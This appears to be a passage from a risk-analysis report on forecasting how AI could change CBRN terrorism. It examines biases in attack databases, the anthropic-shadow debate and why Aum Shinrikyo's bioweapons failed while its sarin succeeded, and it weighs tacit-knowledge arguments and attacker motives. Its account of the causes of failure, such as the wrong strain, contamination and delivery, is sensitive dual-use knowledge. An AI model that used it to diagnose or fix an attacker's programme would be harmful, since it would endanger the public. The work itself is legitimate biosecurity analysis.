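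Aum's biological failures are in the databases because the group later killed people with sarin in Tokyo, which led police to investigate its past. If the cult had broken up in 1994, the databases would probably show nothing, or at most a strange smell in Kameido. Police had no such reason to investigate groups that failed and then gave up, so those groups' failures are the most likely to be missing.

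The arrests of Aum Shinrikyo members didn't reveal the full extent of the cult's biological programme. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of a later study of the cult, writes that the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical programme because it had caused casualties, and that apparently nobody had questioned key members in detail about the biological one. Much of what analysts now know comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), published 17 years after the arrests. *Anthrax revisited*, a review of the history of anthrax, still describes what police and intelligence services uncovered as a small fragment of the programme.

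Unrecognised successes and failures both make the recorded attempt rate too low. An unrecognised success like Oregon also makes the recorded success rate too low, while an unrecognised failure makes it too high. Unrecognised failures are probably far more common, because a failed release leaves no patients. An outbreak that passes for natural is usually small, so the recorded successes will tend to be somewhat deadlier than the average for all successes.

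### What 30 hidden failures would change

If many failures went unseen, the true success rate is lower than it looks, but the danger is not necessarily smaller.

Suppose 1 of the 10 recorded attempts in some period succeeded, and 30 more failed without anyone noticing. The true success rate is then 1 in 40, or 2.5%, instead of 10%. But there were also four times as many attempts as recorded, so the number of successes is still one. A forecaster who expects nothing to change should predict one success in the next period of equal length, whether or not she knows about the other 30 attempts.

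The effect of AI depends on the kind of help it gives attackers. The table holds the number of attempts constant.

| | Recorded attempts only | With 30 hidden failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 40 |
| Successes | 1 | 1 |
| Success rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| Predicted successes if AI doubles the success rate | 2 | 2 |
| Predicted successes if AI turns one failure in nine into a success | 2 | about 5 |
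| Predicted successes if AI raises the success rate to 20% | 2 | 8 |

If AI doubles each attacker's existing chance of success, hidden failures again don't affect the forecast, since 10 attempts at 20% and 40 attempts at 5% both give 2 successes, which doubles to 4. If AI instead raises everyone's chance to 20%, each hidden failure counts as another attempt with that chance, and the forecast rises to 8. If AI turns a certain share of failures into successes, the result falls between these two cases. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many people have tried and failed if she uses a fixed success rate, perhaps taken from an experiment with volunteers, but not if she multiplies the past frequency of successful attacks by an uplift factor.

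Hidden failures also do not change the upper bound of about 6% on the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, because that bound depends only on successful attacks.

The predicted rise from 2 successes to 8 may be too high. Perhaps nobody noticed the other 30 plotters because they were the least capable or the least persistent, people who read a few pages, bought some equipment and lost interest. An AI system might do little for them. If only 5 of the 30 were serious enough to reach the 20% success rate with AI's help, and the other 25 would still have failed, the prediction falls to 3 successes.

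This is probably true of most unseen plotters, but Aum is a counterexample. The cult failed with botulinum toxin in 1990, turned to anthrax in 1992, returned to botulinum in 1993 and went on to sarin, and for most of that time nobody outside the cult was counting its biological failures. Bleek describes a group undeterred by repeated failures and emboldened by the lack of consequences. Plotters can also stay hidden because they are careful, not because they are incompetent. So the 30 might be mostly idlers with one or two groups like Aum among them, and the forecast would depend almost entirely on those one or two.

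### Plots that police stopped or governments kept secret

Some attempts are missing from public lists because an arrest came before any attack, or because the people who knew about them could not disclose them. Al-Qaeda's attempt to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan is an example of the second. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes it as mildly serious, badly carried out and without results, and cites an account based on declassified documents. Before those documents were released, a researcher using only open sources could have known little about the attempt. Nobody outside government can say how many similar files remain closed.

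The missing plots make the attempt rate too low. Leaving out foiled plots also makes the chance that a plot ends in harm look too high. But foiled plots are little help in estimating the chance that a plot would work if nobody interfered, because the police ended them before anyone found out whether the weapon worked. Counting an early arrest as a technical failure would make the weapons look harder to build than the evidence shows.

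Missing attempts could also bias estimates of severity, probably downward. Large, ambitious plots involve more people and purchases, so the police have more chances to notice them. If the police stop a larger share of these plots than of small ones, the attacks that go ahead will be smaller on average than the attacks people planned.

Righetti's model of epidemics started by lone attackers treats arrest as a separate factor. He estimates that between a third and two-thirds of the people able to make a virus would still be caught or stopped, depending on their training, and he keeps those shares the same when he adds AI. A change in those shares could greatly affect the number of attacks. If the police stop half of all plots and none of these appear in the record, the true number of plots is twice the recorded number. An AI system that helped every plotter avoid arrest would then double the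 number of attacks without making anyone better at biology.

Police can also interrupt a programme without knowing that it exists. In autumn 1990 they arrested three Aum leaders for buying land fraudulently, unaware that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on it. One key member told interviewers that the cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid, and it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It did not resume biological work until 1992. No list of foiled plots would have included this one at the time, although the arrests may have been among the more useful in the history of CBRN terrorism.

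### Hoaxes and false alarms

Other errors add attempts that never took place. The FBI has opened numerous cases involving biological agents since 1996. EBSCO notes that many were only threats, although some involved real efforts to produce an agent. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* also mentions reported chemical and biological events that turned out to involve no such agent.

Only 21 of Carus's 180 confirmed cases were attacks or attempts. An analyst who counted all 180 as attempts would overstate the attempt rate by a factor of more than eight and understate the success rate by the same factor.

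Hoaxes distort the record in the opposite direction from hidden failures, by adding attempts that were never real. They raise the attempt rate and lower the success rate in proportion, so they cancel out of a forecast that multiplies the past rate of successes. But they inflate a forecast that applies a fixed success rate to every attempt. With 10 real attempts and 10 hoaxes, a fixed rate of 20% predicts 4 successes when it should predict 2. Hoaxes also lower the average number of deaths per recorded attack, because each one adds an event but no deaths. The cancellation works only if both rates come from the same list. A forecaster who takes her attempt rate from a list full of threats and her success rate from a list of confirmed attacks will overestimate the danger. This mistake is easy to make when the databases differ as much as these do.

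### People who never tried

Some people would like to carry out such an attack but never begin because they expect to fail. The past attempt rate is right to exclude them, but it would be too low for forecasting a period in which AI has convinced some of them that they could succeed. Righetti allows for this by doubling the share of capable people who would try, in two of his three groups, once AI can coach them in the laboratory and in planning. He leaves the share unchanged for biologists with doctorates and laboratory training, who presumably had less reason to doubt themselves.

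It is harder to tell whether these missing attempts make the recorded success rate too high or too low. If people judge their own abilities well, those who went ahead were more capable than those who held back, and the record overstates what the others could have achieved. But people who go ahead despite long odds may be bad at judging them. While working on chemical and biological weapons, Aum also took an interest in plasma guns and sent members to Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's papers on earthquake machines. If groups like this make up much of the record while more sober and capable people held back, the record understates what a capable attacker could do.

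Expecting to fail can also push attackers towards other weapons. Bleek reports that Asahara concluded from his followers' failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The cult's chemical programme, which had run alongside the biological one, eventually replaced it. Chemical attacks make up a large majority of those in the databases, and some may result from choices like this. If so, the low number of biological attempts partly reflects how difficult attackers believed biological weapons to be, and AI could change that belief whether or not it changed the actual difficulty.

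### The same few cases

Analysts filter the record further when they choose which cases to discuss. People remember the attacks that hurt someone, so a short list of famous cases makes severity and the success rate look too high. A reader who takes the list for the whole record will also think attempts were rarer than they were. In Tin and colleagues' figures, 2 of the 390 attacks, the Tokyo sarin attack and the Oregon poisonings, account for about 44% of all injuries.

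Relying on famous cases doesn't always lead to alarm. Nonproliferation e-Learning's text draws a reassuring conclusion from six of them. Famous cases tend to be the more harmful ones, so using them would have pushed the conclusion toward alarm. If the text is too reassuring, the small number of cases is a more likely reason.

Fame also affects what researchers study in depth. According to Bleek, most writing about Aum, the best-known case, deals with the sarin attacks or the cult's bizarre character, and far less covers its failed biological programme. The failures matter more for a forecast about AI, because a good adviser might have made a difference there. Estimates of the fourth quantity, the effect of AI, therefore depend on the part of the case that is least documented.

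### Anthropic shadow

Another selection effect arises because someone has to be alive to keep the records. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of huge catastrophes from history will underestimate it, because no one can find in their own past an event that would have prevented them from existing. For example, we could never discover that an object 100 kilometres wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, so on this view we can't infer anything about how often such objects arrive from the absence of a recent impact.

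Their simplest model has two numbers. P is the chance that a catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, occurs in some period. Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. Take P as 50% and Q as 10%, and imagine 100 planets like ours. Fifty have no eruption. The other fifty have one, and people survive it on only five. Observers therefore exist on 55 planets, and on just 5 of those, or 1 in 11, do they find an eruption in their past. The true chance was 1 in 2, so it is 5.5 times what the survivors' records suggest. The general formula for this factor is:

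true chance ÷ chance as seen by survivors = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

As the probability that humanity survives an event (Q) approaches zero, the factor by which the historical record understates that event's probability grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake and that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. He holds that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, even if we could not easily have had other evidence. Life's long survival is itself evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. He agrees that survivors will tend to have seen fewer eruptions than the true rate would imply, but argues that the two effects cancel, so someone with a long record should believe that the true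 rate is close to the observed one.

If P is the probability of an eruption in any period and Q is the probability that humanity survives one, then the probability of a particular history of n periods with k eruptions, all survived, is P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k. The last term does not depend on P, so it can't favour one value of P over another. What remains is the formula for a coin that came up heads k times in n tosses. Thomas imagines a man tossing a coin beside a dog that sometimes barks at heads. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

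The factor of 5.5 assumes we already know that P is 1 in 2. In that case, we should expect survivors to have seen eruptions in about 1 period in 11. It doesn't follow that someone who sees eruptions in 1 period in 11 should believe P is 1 in 2. If P were 1 in 2, humanity would survive 20 periods only about once in 156,000 tries, compared with about 18% of the time if P were 1 in 11.

Thomas assumes that ordinary reasoning about chance still holds when the outcome affects how many observers there will ever be. He acknowledges that this step is bound to be controversial, and some philosophers who work on these puzzles would not accept it. Within the simple model, though, his position seems stronger than theirs.

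Forecasters of CBRN attacks can mostly ignore this philosophical dispute. An attack that kills 10,000 people, or 100,000, leaves billions alive to investigate it. Q is then 1, so the factor in the formula is also 1 whatever the value of P, and no correction is needed. Even if one in a thousand attacks of some kind would end humanity, the correction would be at most about 0.1%, far smaller than the other uncertainties in the record.

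The argument could apply to an engineered pathogen capable of killing everyone. But Ćirković and colleagues were thinking mainly of natural hazards, which leave craters and layers of ash over millions of years, and they note that such a long record is generally little help in judging dangers that people create. The record of biological weapons in private hands covers only a few decades. Even taken at face value, it is too short to offer much reassurance about extinction.

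## Did past attackers fail because the task is hard or because they were bad at it?

Aum Shinrikyo ran what Bleek calls the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a state, but the programme killed nobody. Whether that is reassuring depends on what went wrong inside the cult.

Danzig and colleagues based their study of the cult on interviews with former members, some on death row. The prison limited interviews to an hour and banned recording, and only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological programme, did not want to talk to them, and Japan's rules on condemned prisoners would have prevented it anyway. Their account of why the biological programme failed therefore depends on other people's memories, especially those of Tomomasa Nakagawa, the personal doctor of the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara.

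### The people and the money

Six men led the cult's scientific work. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics and worked in research at a steel company. Fumihiro Joyu had a master's degree in telecommunications and had quit Japan's space agency after a month. Kiyohide Hayakawa, the cult's buyer, had trained in landscape planning and worked for a construction firm. Nakagawa had been a junior doctor for about a year. Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Endo had a degree from a university of agriculture and veterinary medicine and had then done genetic research related to AIDS as a graduate student at Kyoto University.

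Few terrorist groups have had a team like this, but only Endo's training was related to the biological task, and only loosely. He had studied viruses, while the two agents Aum seriously pursued, anthrax and botulinum toxin, come from bacteria. Bleek notes that he lacked practical experience with bacteria. Some accounts describe him as a PhD virologist, although he seems never to have finished the degree. Kenichi Hirose, who ran botulinum production under him, was a physicist.

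Money was not the main constraint. Aum was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, according to Bleek. It also spent about $7 million on the February 1990 parliamentary election, in which Asahara received 1,783 votes. After that humiliation he ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, and within months they were spraying what they had made around Tokyo.

### The biological work

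Danzig and colleagues estimate that the cult's homemade tanks could have produced about 450 metric tons of liquid in the botulinum programme, nearly all of it the broth in which bacteria grow. One member fell into a tank and almost drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Nakagawa bought 2,000 to 3,000 mice to test the product. The tests found no toxic effect, though some mice died, which left him unsure. According to Bleek, the cult sprayed the liquid anyway.

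Danzig and colleagues list five possible reasons for the failure and think several or all may have applied. The cult may have had the wrong bacteria, grown them in the wrong conditions, let other organisms contaminate the tanks, spoiled the product afterwards or delivered too little of it.

The anthrax programme of 1992 and 1993 also failed. Aum's bacteria were a vaccine strain. Two important members said the team knew this and hoped to make the strain lethal by genetic engineering, which Bleek thinks they almost certainly could not have done. Several members accidentally inhaled the product and were not harmed.

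Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for both failures is that Aum never had a dangerous organism. If so, the cult failed at the first step, and its lack of victims isn't evidence of how hard the later steps would have been. Its crude tanks and the repeated failures of its spraying equipment are some separate evidence about those steps. Bleek calls the overall failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had solved the problem that stopped it, other problems would probably have stopped it instead.

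### The same cult with a chemical weapon

Aum's chemical programme also began badly. Zanders recounts in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that the cult tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group with sarin in March 1994, but the sprayer on its van malfunctioned and contaminated its operators. Three months later the cult killed people with sarin in Matsumoto, and nine months after that it attacked the Tokyo subway.

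Danzig and colleagues report that before the Tokyo attack, the cult had used or tried to use biological agents against six targets and chemical agents against eleven, despite repeated accidents. They conclude that early failures by such a group should serve as a warning, because the group may eventually succeed if it persists.

The chemical programme still fell far short of its aims. Aum built a plant meant to produce sarin by the ton, and in late 1994 it tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers to get the plant working. Danzig and colleagues first believed the plant had made a small amount of sarin, but in their second edition they concluded that the cult made considerable quantities in the laboratory and never reached factory production. Nakagawa told them the cult would have reached it within a few years. Nobody can check that, but if he is right, the police raids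 that followed the Tokyo attack prevented something much worse.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, gave one explanation for why the chemists succeeded where the biologists failed. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said when his team presented its findings, whereas a properly trained person making a chemical weapon can "follow the recipe" (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, Global Security Newswire, 2011). His team considers chemical weapons the more accessible choice for a terrorist group that wants to kill many people.

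Aum's chemical and biological programmes are unusually useful to compare because they had so much in common. Asahara led both, the same inner circle ran them, and both worked in secret with the cult's money. Bad leadership alone therefore can't explain why the chemical programme killed people and the biological one did not. But the programmes differed in expertise as well as in task. The chemical programme had a chemist, Tsuchiya, while the biological programme had Endo, a virologist, trying to grow bacteria. If Aum had recruited an experienced bacteriologist and no chemist, the results might have been quite different, and analysts might have concluded that chemical weapons were the harder task.

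### Secrecy, hierarchy and haste

Aum kept its weapons work almost entirely within the leadership. By Bleek's count, roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary members helped in the production buildings, probably often without knowing what they were making. This protected the secret but limited the programmes to the skills of a few people in a cult of about 10,000 Japanese members. Danzig and colleagues expect other groups to face the same dilemma, because any outside expert who could help them could also expose them.

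Fear of discovery affected smaller decisions too. The cult didn't order bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because the police could have traced the purchase. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult also preferred to do much of its other work itself, including jobs that outsiders would have done better. They attribute this partly to secrecy and partly to a belief that doing the work itself was faster and cheaper.

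Members rose through the hierarchy by showing devotion. Asahara gave his scientists religious titles for enduring harsh spiritual training, and later made them ministers in an imitation government. Endo had proposed a ritual in which new followers paid thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood. This hierarchy was good at starting and funding projects, but it left technical decisions to people poorly placed to make them, and the work suffered.

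Disagreeing was also dangerous. In 1989 the leaders strangled a member who wanted to leave after seeing a friend die. Later that year Nakagawa, who had taken part in the murder of a lawyer and his family, became depressed. Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, where a screen played the leader's sermons day and night. Nakagawa said he came out trusting Asahara. It is hard to imagine him, or anyone who had watched this, insisting a few months later that the toxin didn't work.

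Haste made the cult's problems worse. It considered buying a commercial sprayer, but delivery would have taken two months, so Asahara told his followers to build one. Their sprayer broke down repeatedly, and Nakagawa compared the result to a whale spouting. The problem was not a lack of knowledge, since everyone involved knew a better machine existed.

Failure also did Asahara surprisingly little harm. Before the 1990 attack, he had called his followers to a seminar on a distant island, where they would supposedly be safe from the coming disaster. The attack failed, but about 1,000 people came, and many of them gave up their ordinary lives to join the cult full time. He therefore had little reason to find out why the weapon had not worked.

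### If Aum could not do it, who can?

After September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. Bergen suggests that officials might have been more sceptical that al-Qaeda could carry out a large CBRN attack if they had known more about the history of these weapons, especially Aum's experience with them. On this view, Aum failed despite having more money, more scientists and more freedom from the police than almost any terrorist group before or since, so weaker groups will fail too.

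Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of practical experience for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. They told her that biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may change this less in the near term than people assume. Olvera accepts that AI can make some steps easier, such as understanding technical papers or planning purchases, and that automated laboratories could one day reduce the skill required.

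Eleanor Marshall and Antonia Juelich had often heard law-enforcement and security officials say that the Aum cult's failure shows the danger to be exaggerated. They rejected that inference in War on the Rocks on 20 November 2026, arguing that "Aum had biologists and still failed" treats biological expertise as one thing that a group either has or lacks. Endo knew some biology, but not the biology of the organisms he was trying to use. A weapons programme also needs several other sciences and a good deal of engineering, which one person is unlikely to master, and Endo gave important jobs to people with no biological training. Vladimir Ovchinsky set out Marshall and Juelich's case for Russian readers in *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and Bioterrorism", 2026).

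They make a similar point about al-Qaeda, which hoped that hiring a specialist would be a quick and cheap way to start a biological programme. The specialist, a microbiologist called Abdur Rauf Ahmed, complained that he had too little money, staff and time. A list of terrorist groups with "access to a microbiologist" would include al-Qaeda, even though Ahmed was unwilling to do laboratory work himself.

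So far the argument is persuasive. Aum lacked much of the necessary knowledge, so we can't infer from its failure what a group with that knowledge would achieve. An analyst who assumes Aum had the knowledge could take its failure as proof that knowledge isn't enough.

Marshall and Juelich go further, arguing that AI could remove organisational obstacles as well as technical ones. They base this on Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgent group in Nigeria. According to Ovchinsky's summary, factions of the group set up specialised units that use AI to answer difficult questions, pass on instructions and improve operations after a failure. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", and reports that militants had made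 AI part of their routine operations.

This is good evidence that an armed group can organise itself to use AI, but weaker evidence that AI would have prevented Aum's failure. Boko Haram's fighters want to improve operations they already know how to carry out, and they find out quickly when something goes wrong. A chatbot could have told Asahara that the toxin was useless, but Aum had already got discouraging results from Nakagawa's tests on mice and carried on anyway.

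Danzig and colleagues' argument about organisation is most convincing on secrecy. They describe a choice between keeping a secret and bringing in people with skills. A group can avoid this choice by consulting an AI system instead of recruiting, although the company that runs the system may notice the questions. A small group could also do more of the planning itself and would need less hierarchy, but it would still need people to do the physical work.

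### Skills that are hard to write down

Many people who think AI will make little difference point to *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing or from a mentor and struggle to pass on in writing. A cook with a good recipe can still ruin a soufflé. If biological weapons depend on skills like this, a chatbot that can draw on every published paper may not help much.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the best-known version of this argument in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and much of her evidence comes from states. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of people working on biological weapons. Yet when it moved anthrax work to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, written procedures from older sites were not enough. The plant took years to get results and needed people who had done the work before. Iraq also ran a well-funded programme in the 1980s and filled bombs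 and warheads with biological agents, but these weapons would probably have spread the agents poorly. If governments with large budgets and legal access to materials struggled, a terrorist group should find it harder still. *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014), by James Revill and Catherine Jefferson, likewise argues that assessments of new technology should account for hands-on skills.

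States are an imperfect comparison for terrorists, because an army wants a weapon that it can store, aim and rely on, while a terrorist may be content with something cruder that works once. The Soviet experience therefore exaggerates the difficulty of a small attack. It is more useful for judging an attack meant to kill 10,000 people with an agent that does not spread from person to person, because the attacker would need large quantities and effective delivery, much as an army would.

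State programmes were often badly run as well. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames their difficulties on secrecy, political interference and poor management, as well as missing skills. Governments hid parts of their secret programmes even from their own scientists. The difficulties at Stepnogorsk and in Iraq, like Aum's, therefore partly reflect poor organisation.

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, think analysts rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. For *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) and four colleagues drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They complain that the term covers any know-how an experiment might require. They also think the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

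Olvera's interviewees also have decades of practical experience, and they reach a more reassuring conclusion. Part of the disagreement must come from the two groups having different tasks in mind. Jia and colleagues ask about the simplest harmful project, and someone could accept their answer and still think that a weapon able to kill thousands is very hard to make. It would help if both sides specified a threshold of harm.

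Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND make the most direct case against the tacit-knowledge argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They argue that AI companies' safety assessments wrongly assume that weapons work requires skills nobody can put into words. They divide such a project into the elements it needs to succeed, and argue that language models can describe those elements well enough to guide a user. In a 2024 article with RAND's president, Jason Matheny, they conceded that some groups still faced barriers such as access to laboratories, but said that "those barriers are falling apart" (quoted in Unpublished's *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*).

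Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who killed 77 people in July 2011. He had no formal training in chemistry, no laboratory career and no mentor, but he made the explosives for a large bomb on a farm, mostly alone and from written instructions. He set off the bomb in Oslo, where it killed eight people. In 2010, an expert might well have said that an untrained man would lack the necessary feel for making such a bomb.

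Breivik is a good counterexample to the claim that complex technical work always needs a teacher. But he worked with chemicals, for which, by Danzig's account, a recipe can be enough. His manifesto also recommended biological weapons, anthrax above all, yet Bleek knows of no evidence that he obtained the bacteria or the means to use them. He may have found the biology too hard, or he may never have tried because a bomb would do. Brent and McKelvey also chose him because he succeeded, and one success doesn't show how many other self-taught bomb makers gave up or injured themselves.

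The dispute over tacit knowledge is partly about what novices lack when they fail in a laboratory. Scientists from SecureBio and RAND read transcripts from volunteers who had used chatbots in a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. Homeland Security Newswire notes that this suggests tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Why novices fail matters for forecasts because better models can correct bad advice, while manual skill may improve only with practice.

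An attacker with both kinds of knowledge could still be unable to get the supplies he needs. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* warns that AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but says that it will not let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the supply chain.

### An expert with a limited method

The anthrax letters of 2001 are almost the reverse of Aum's programme. If the FBI is right about Bruce Ivins, the attacker worked alone, with no leader to overrule him. He was a specialist with years of experience of anthrax, a dangerous strain and access to an excellent laboratory, yet his attack killed only five people.

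The death toll of five is weak evidence that the task is hard even for an expert, because the sender chose a method that limited the harm. The sender put small amounts of anthrax in a handful of envelopes, with notes that told the recipients what it was or advised them to take penicillin. Those warnings suggest that the sender wasn't trying to kill as many people as possible. As the biosecurity researcher Steph Batalis told Transformer, having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use such a weapon.

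If the FBI identified the right man, the 2001 anthrax letters show that one person with the right training and materials can prepare a deadly biological agent without a large organisation. We can't infer from them whether he could have killed thousands.

### Why the outcomes can't separate the explanations

With the other main cases beside these two, the difficulty becomes easier to see.

| Attacker and weapon | Expertise for the task | Organisation | Aim | Result |
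|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, botulinum toxin and anthrax | Poor match: a virologist working with bacteria | Secretive; leader overruled technical judgement | Mass killing | Nobody known to have been harmed |
| Aum, sarin | Good match: a trained chemist | The same | Targeted killing, then mass killing | Deaths in two attacks |
| Sender of the anthrax letters, if Ivins | Excellent | One person | Unsettled | Five deaths |
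| Rajneeshees, salmonella | Adequate: the group had medical staff | Small circle within a cult | Illness, not death | Hundreds ill |
| Al-Qaeda, anthrax | A microbiologist who would not do laboratory work | Short of staff, money and time | Mass killing | No weapon |

The two groups in the table that wanted to kill on a large scale with biological agents lacked suitable expertise and were badly organised. The one attacker who was probably an expert may not have wanted mass killing. The Rajneeshees were competent enough for what they attempted, which was an easier task. No attacker in the table had the right expertise, a well-run effort and a clear aim of killing thousands with a biological weapon, so the record contains no direct test of whether such an attacker would succeed.

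Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Several causes vary together in the data, so different explanations fit the outcomes equally well. A simple model shows how much this matters for AI. For an attacker who does want mass killing, suppose that:

chance of success = T × K × O

T, the chance that a well-informed and well-run group would succeed, measures how hard the task is. K is the fraction of that chance left after accounting for the attacker's lack of knowledge, and O is the fraction left after accounting for poor organisation. I invented the figures below so that every explanation gives past attackers the same 1% chance of success.

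| Why past attackers failed | T | K | O | Chance in the past | Knowledge gap filled, organisation still poor | Both problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly because the task is hard | 4% | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Mainly because they lacked knowledge | 40% | 1/20 | 1/2 | 1% | 20% | 40% |
| Mainly because they were badly organised | 40% | 1/2 | 1/20 | 1% | 2% | 40% |

If past attackers mainly lacked knowledge, an attacker with a perfect adviser and a bad organisation has a 20% chance of success. Under the other two explanations, the chance is 2%, although all three fit the past equally well.

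To tell the three explanations apart, analysts need cases in which only one factor changes. Aum's two programmes come closest, because the same organisation ran both, but the task and how well the scientist suited it changed together. More cases like the past ones would not help, because a thousand such attackers would produce about ten successes under any of the explanations.

People who think the task is hard and people who blame Aum's management would both predict that an attacker with good advice and a poor organisation will probably fail. They disagree about what happens if AI also makes groups better run, or lets one competent person work without a group. The chance of success is then still only 4% on the first view, but 40% on the second. Marshall and Juelich's claim about organisation therefore matters a great deal, but it has the least evidence of any part of their case.

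The dispute over tacit knowledge affects the middle row. Suppose the 1/20 for missing knowledge is the product of 1/4 for things an adviser can explain and 1/5 for skills that only practice can teach. An AI system that fills only the first gap raises the chance of success from 1% to 4%, rather than to 20%. If Brent and McKelvey are right that nearly everything important can be put into words, the forecast moves back towards 20%.

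The model treats knowledge and organisation as separate, but they probably aren't. A well-run group tests its product, notices that it doesn't work and tries to find out why. In a badly run group, the leader may never learn that the product doesn't work, or may use it anyway. Filling the knowledge gap might therefore help a group like Aum less than the table suggests, while a capable loner who is willing to take advice could gain more.

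## Who tries to carry out such attacks, and could AI change that?

A capable loner who follows good advice is dangerous only if he wants to use it to kill people. There is less evidence about what past CBRN attackers wanted than about what they did, but START's databases at least record who they were.

Lauren Pinson, a START researcher, compared lone actors with organisations across 458 CBRN events from 1990 to 2011. *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, START's summary of a talk she gave, classes 14% of the perpetrators as lone actors, meaning individuals and cells with no ties to a larger group. That is roughly 64 events in 22 years. Of the lone actors' events, 51% ended in an attack, compared with 42% for formal organisations. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that lone actors are more competent. Crude attacks take less preparation, and a lone actor who gives up leaves fewer traces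 than a group does, so the record probably misses more of the lone actors' abandoned plots.

In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) found that lone actors' plots and attacks had been cruder, smaller and less frequent than those of formal groups. Lone actors were driven less by shared religious or ethnic causes than by narrow or purely personal ones. Pinson said in her talk that they "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares", though she and Ackerman consider them a real threat, at least as a source of mass disruption.

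Binder's more recent file on individuals, which includes criminals, lists 541 people who used or tried to use CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024, and it shows how personal their motives can be.

| Motive | Acted alone | In a small cell | In a formal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 136 | 36 | 6 |
| Islamist | 11 | 42 | 115 |
| Right-wing | 12 | 13 | 31 |
| Cult | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Other or unknown | 25 | 6 | 62 |
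| Total | 184 | 97 | 260 |

Nearly three-quarters of the people who acted alone were criminals. Binder notes that many criminal attackers release a chemical or toxin on the public to hurt an employer or a business rival. One criminal organisation released a moderately dangerous chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017. It had access to a much more dangerous one through its own fumigation company but apparently didn't use it, so something other than a lack of means kept those attacks small.

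Excluding the criminals and the 21 loners whose motives are unknown leaves 27 people in nine decades. Forecasters have little other evidence of how often lone terrorists attempt CBRN attacks, and many of the 27 presumably never hoped to kill thousands.

### Why most killers use something else

In 2016 Omar Mateen, an American inspired by Islamic State, shot 49 people dead at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. No terrorist group had trained him. Bergen, in CTC Sentinel, compares this with the anthrax letters, which killed five people even though their sender, if the FBI is right, was one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers. He concludes that terrorists keep using proven methods because they are easy. Driving a vehicle into a crowd takes even less preparation, and an Islamic State supporter killed 14 people that way in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025.

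The comparison somewhat overstates how deadly guns are relative to anthrax, because the Pulse nightclub shooting was the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since 2001, while the anthrax letters carried warnings that probably saved lives. Even so, someone who wants to kill a few dozen people has little reason to spend months making a biological weapon.

As a rough illustration, suppose an attacker wants only to maximize expected deaths and could kill 49 people with a rifle. A biological plot with a 1% chance of working would have to kill 4,900 people when it worked to be equally attractive. If AI raised the chance to 10%, 490 would be enough. Few attackers think like this, and many would prefer a certain result to a gamble. But a better chance of success could still draw in people who would otherwise have used a rifle, so the attempt rate is not independent of the success rate.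 AI might also make bombings and shootings deadlier, which would raise the number of deaths a biological plot would have to match.

An attacker who wants to kill most of the human race, as R.I.S.E. did, cannot do it with a rifle. The preference for guns is therefore poor evidence about the very few attackers who want an epidemic, though it is good evidence about the many who want dozens of deaths.

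Some attackers mainly want attention. ADF Magazine's *Extremist groups seek CBRN weapons* (2015) argues that these weapons attract media coverage that conventional attacks do not, and that threatening to use them may be enough. Ackerman and Pinson found that lone actors' CBRN attacks tend to get better coverage than those of formal organisations. Attackers who want attention don't need a weapon that works well. If AI encouraged more of them, the databases would show more attempts but hardly any more deaths.

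### Able people and willing people

Many people who worry about AI think the world has been safe because few people have been both able and willing to carry out a biological attack. According to Transformer, AI could shrink this gap between skill and motivation. It quotes Dario Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which argues that there may be many malicious people, and that if they all had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Amodei also expects AI to help some people who already have the expertise do more damage than they could alone.

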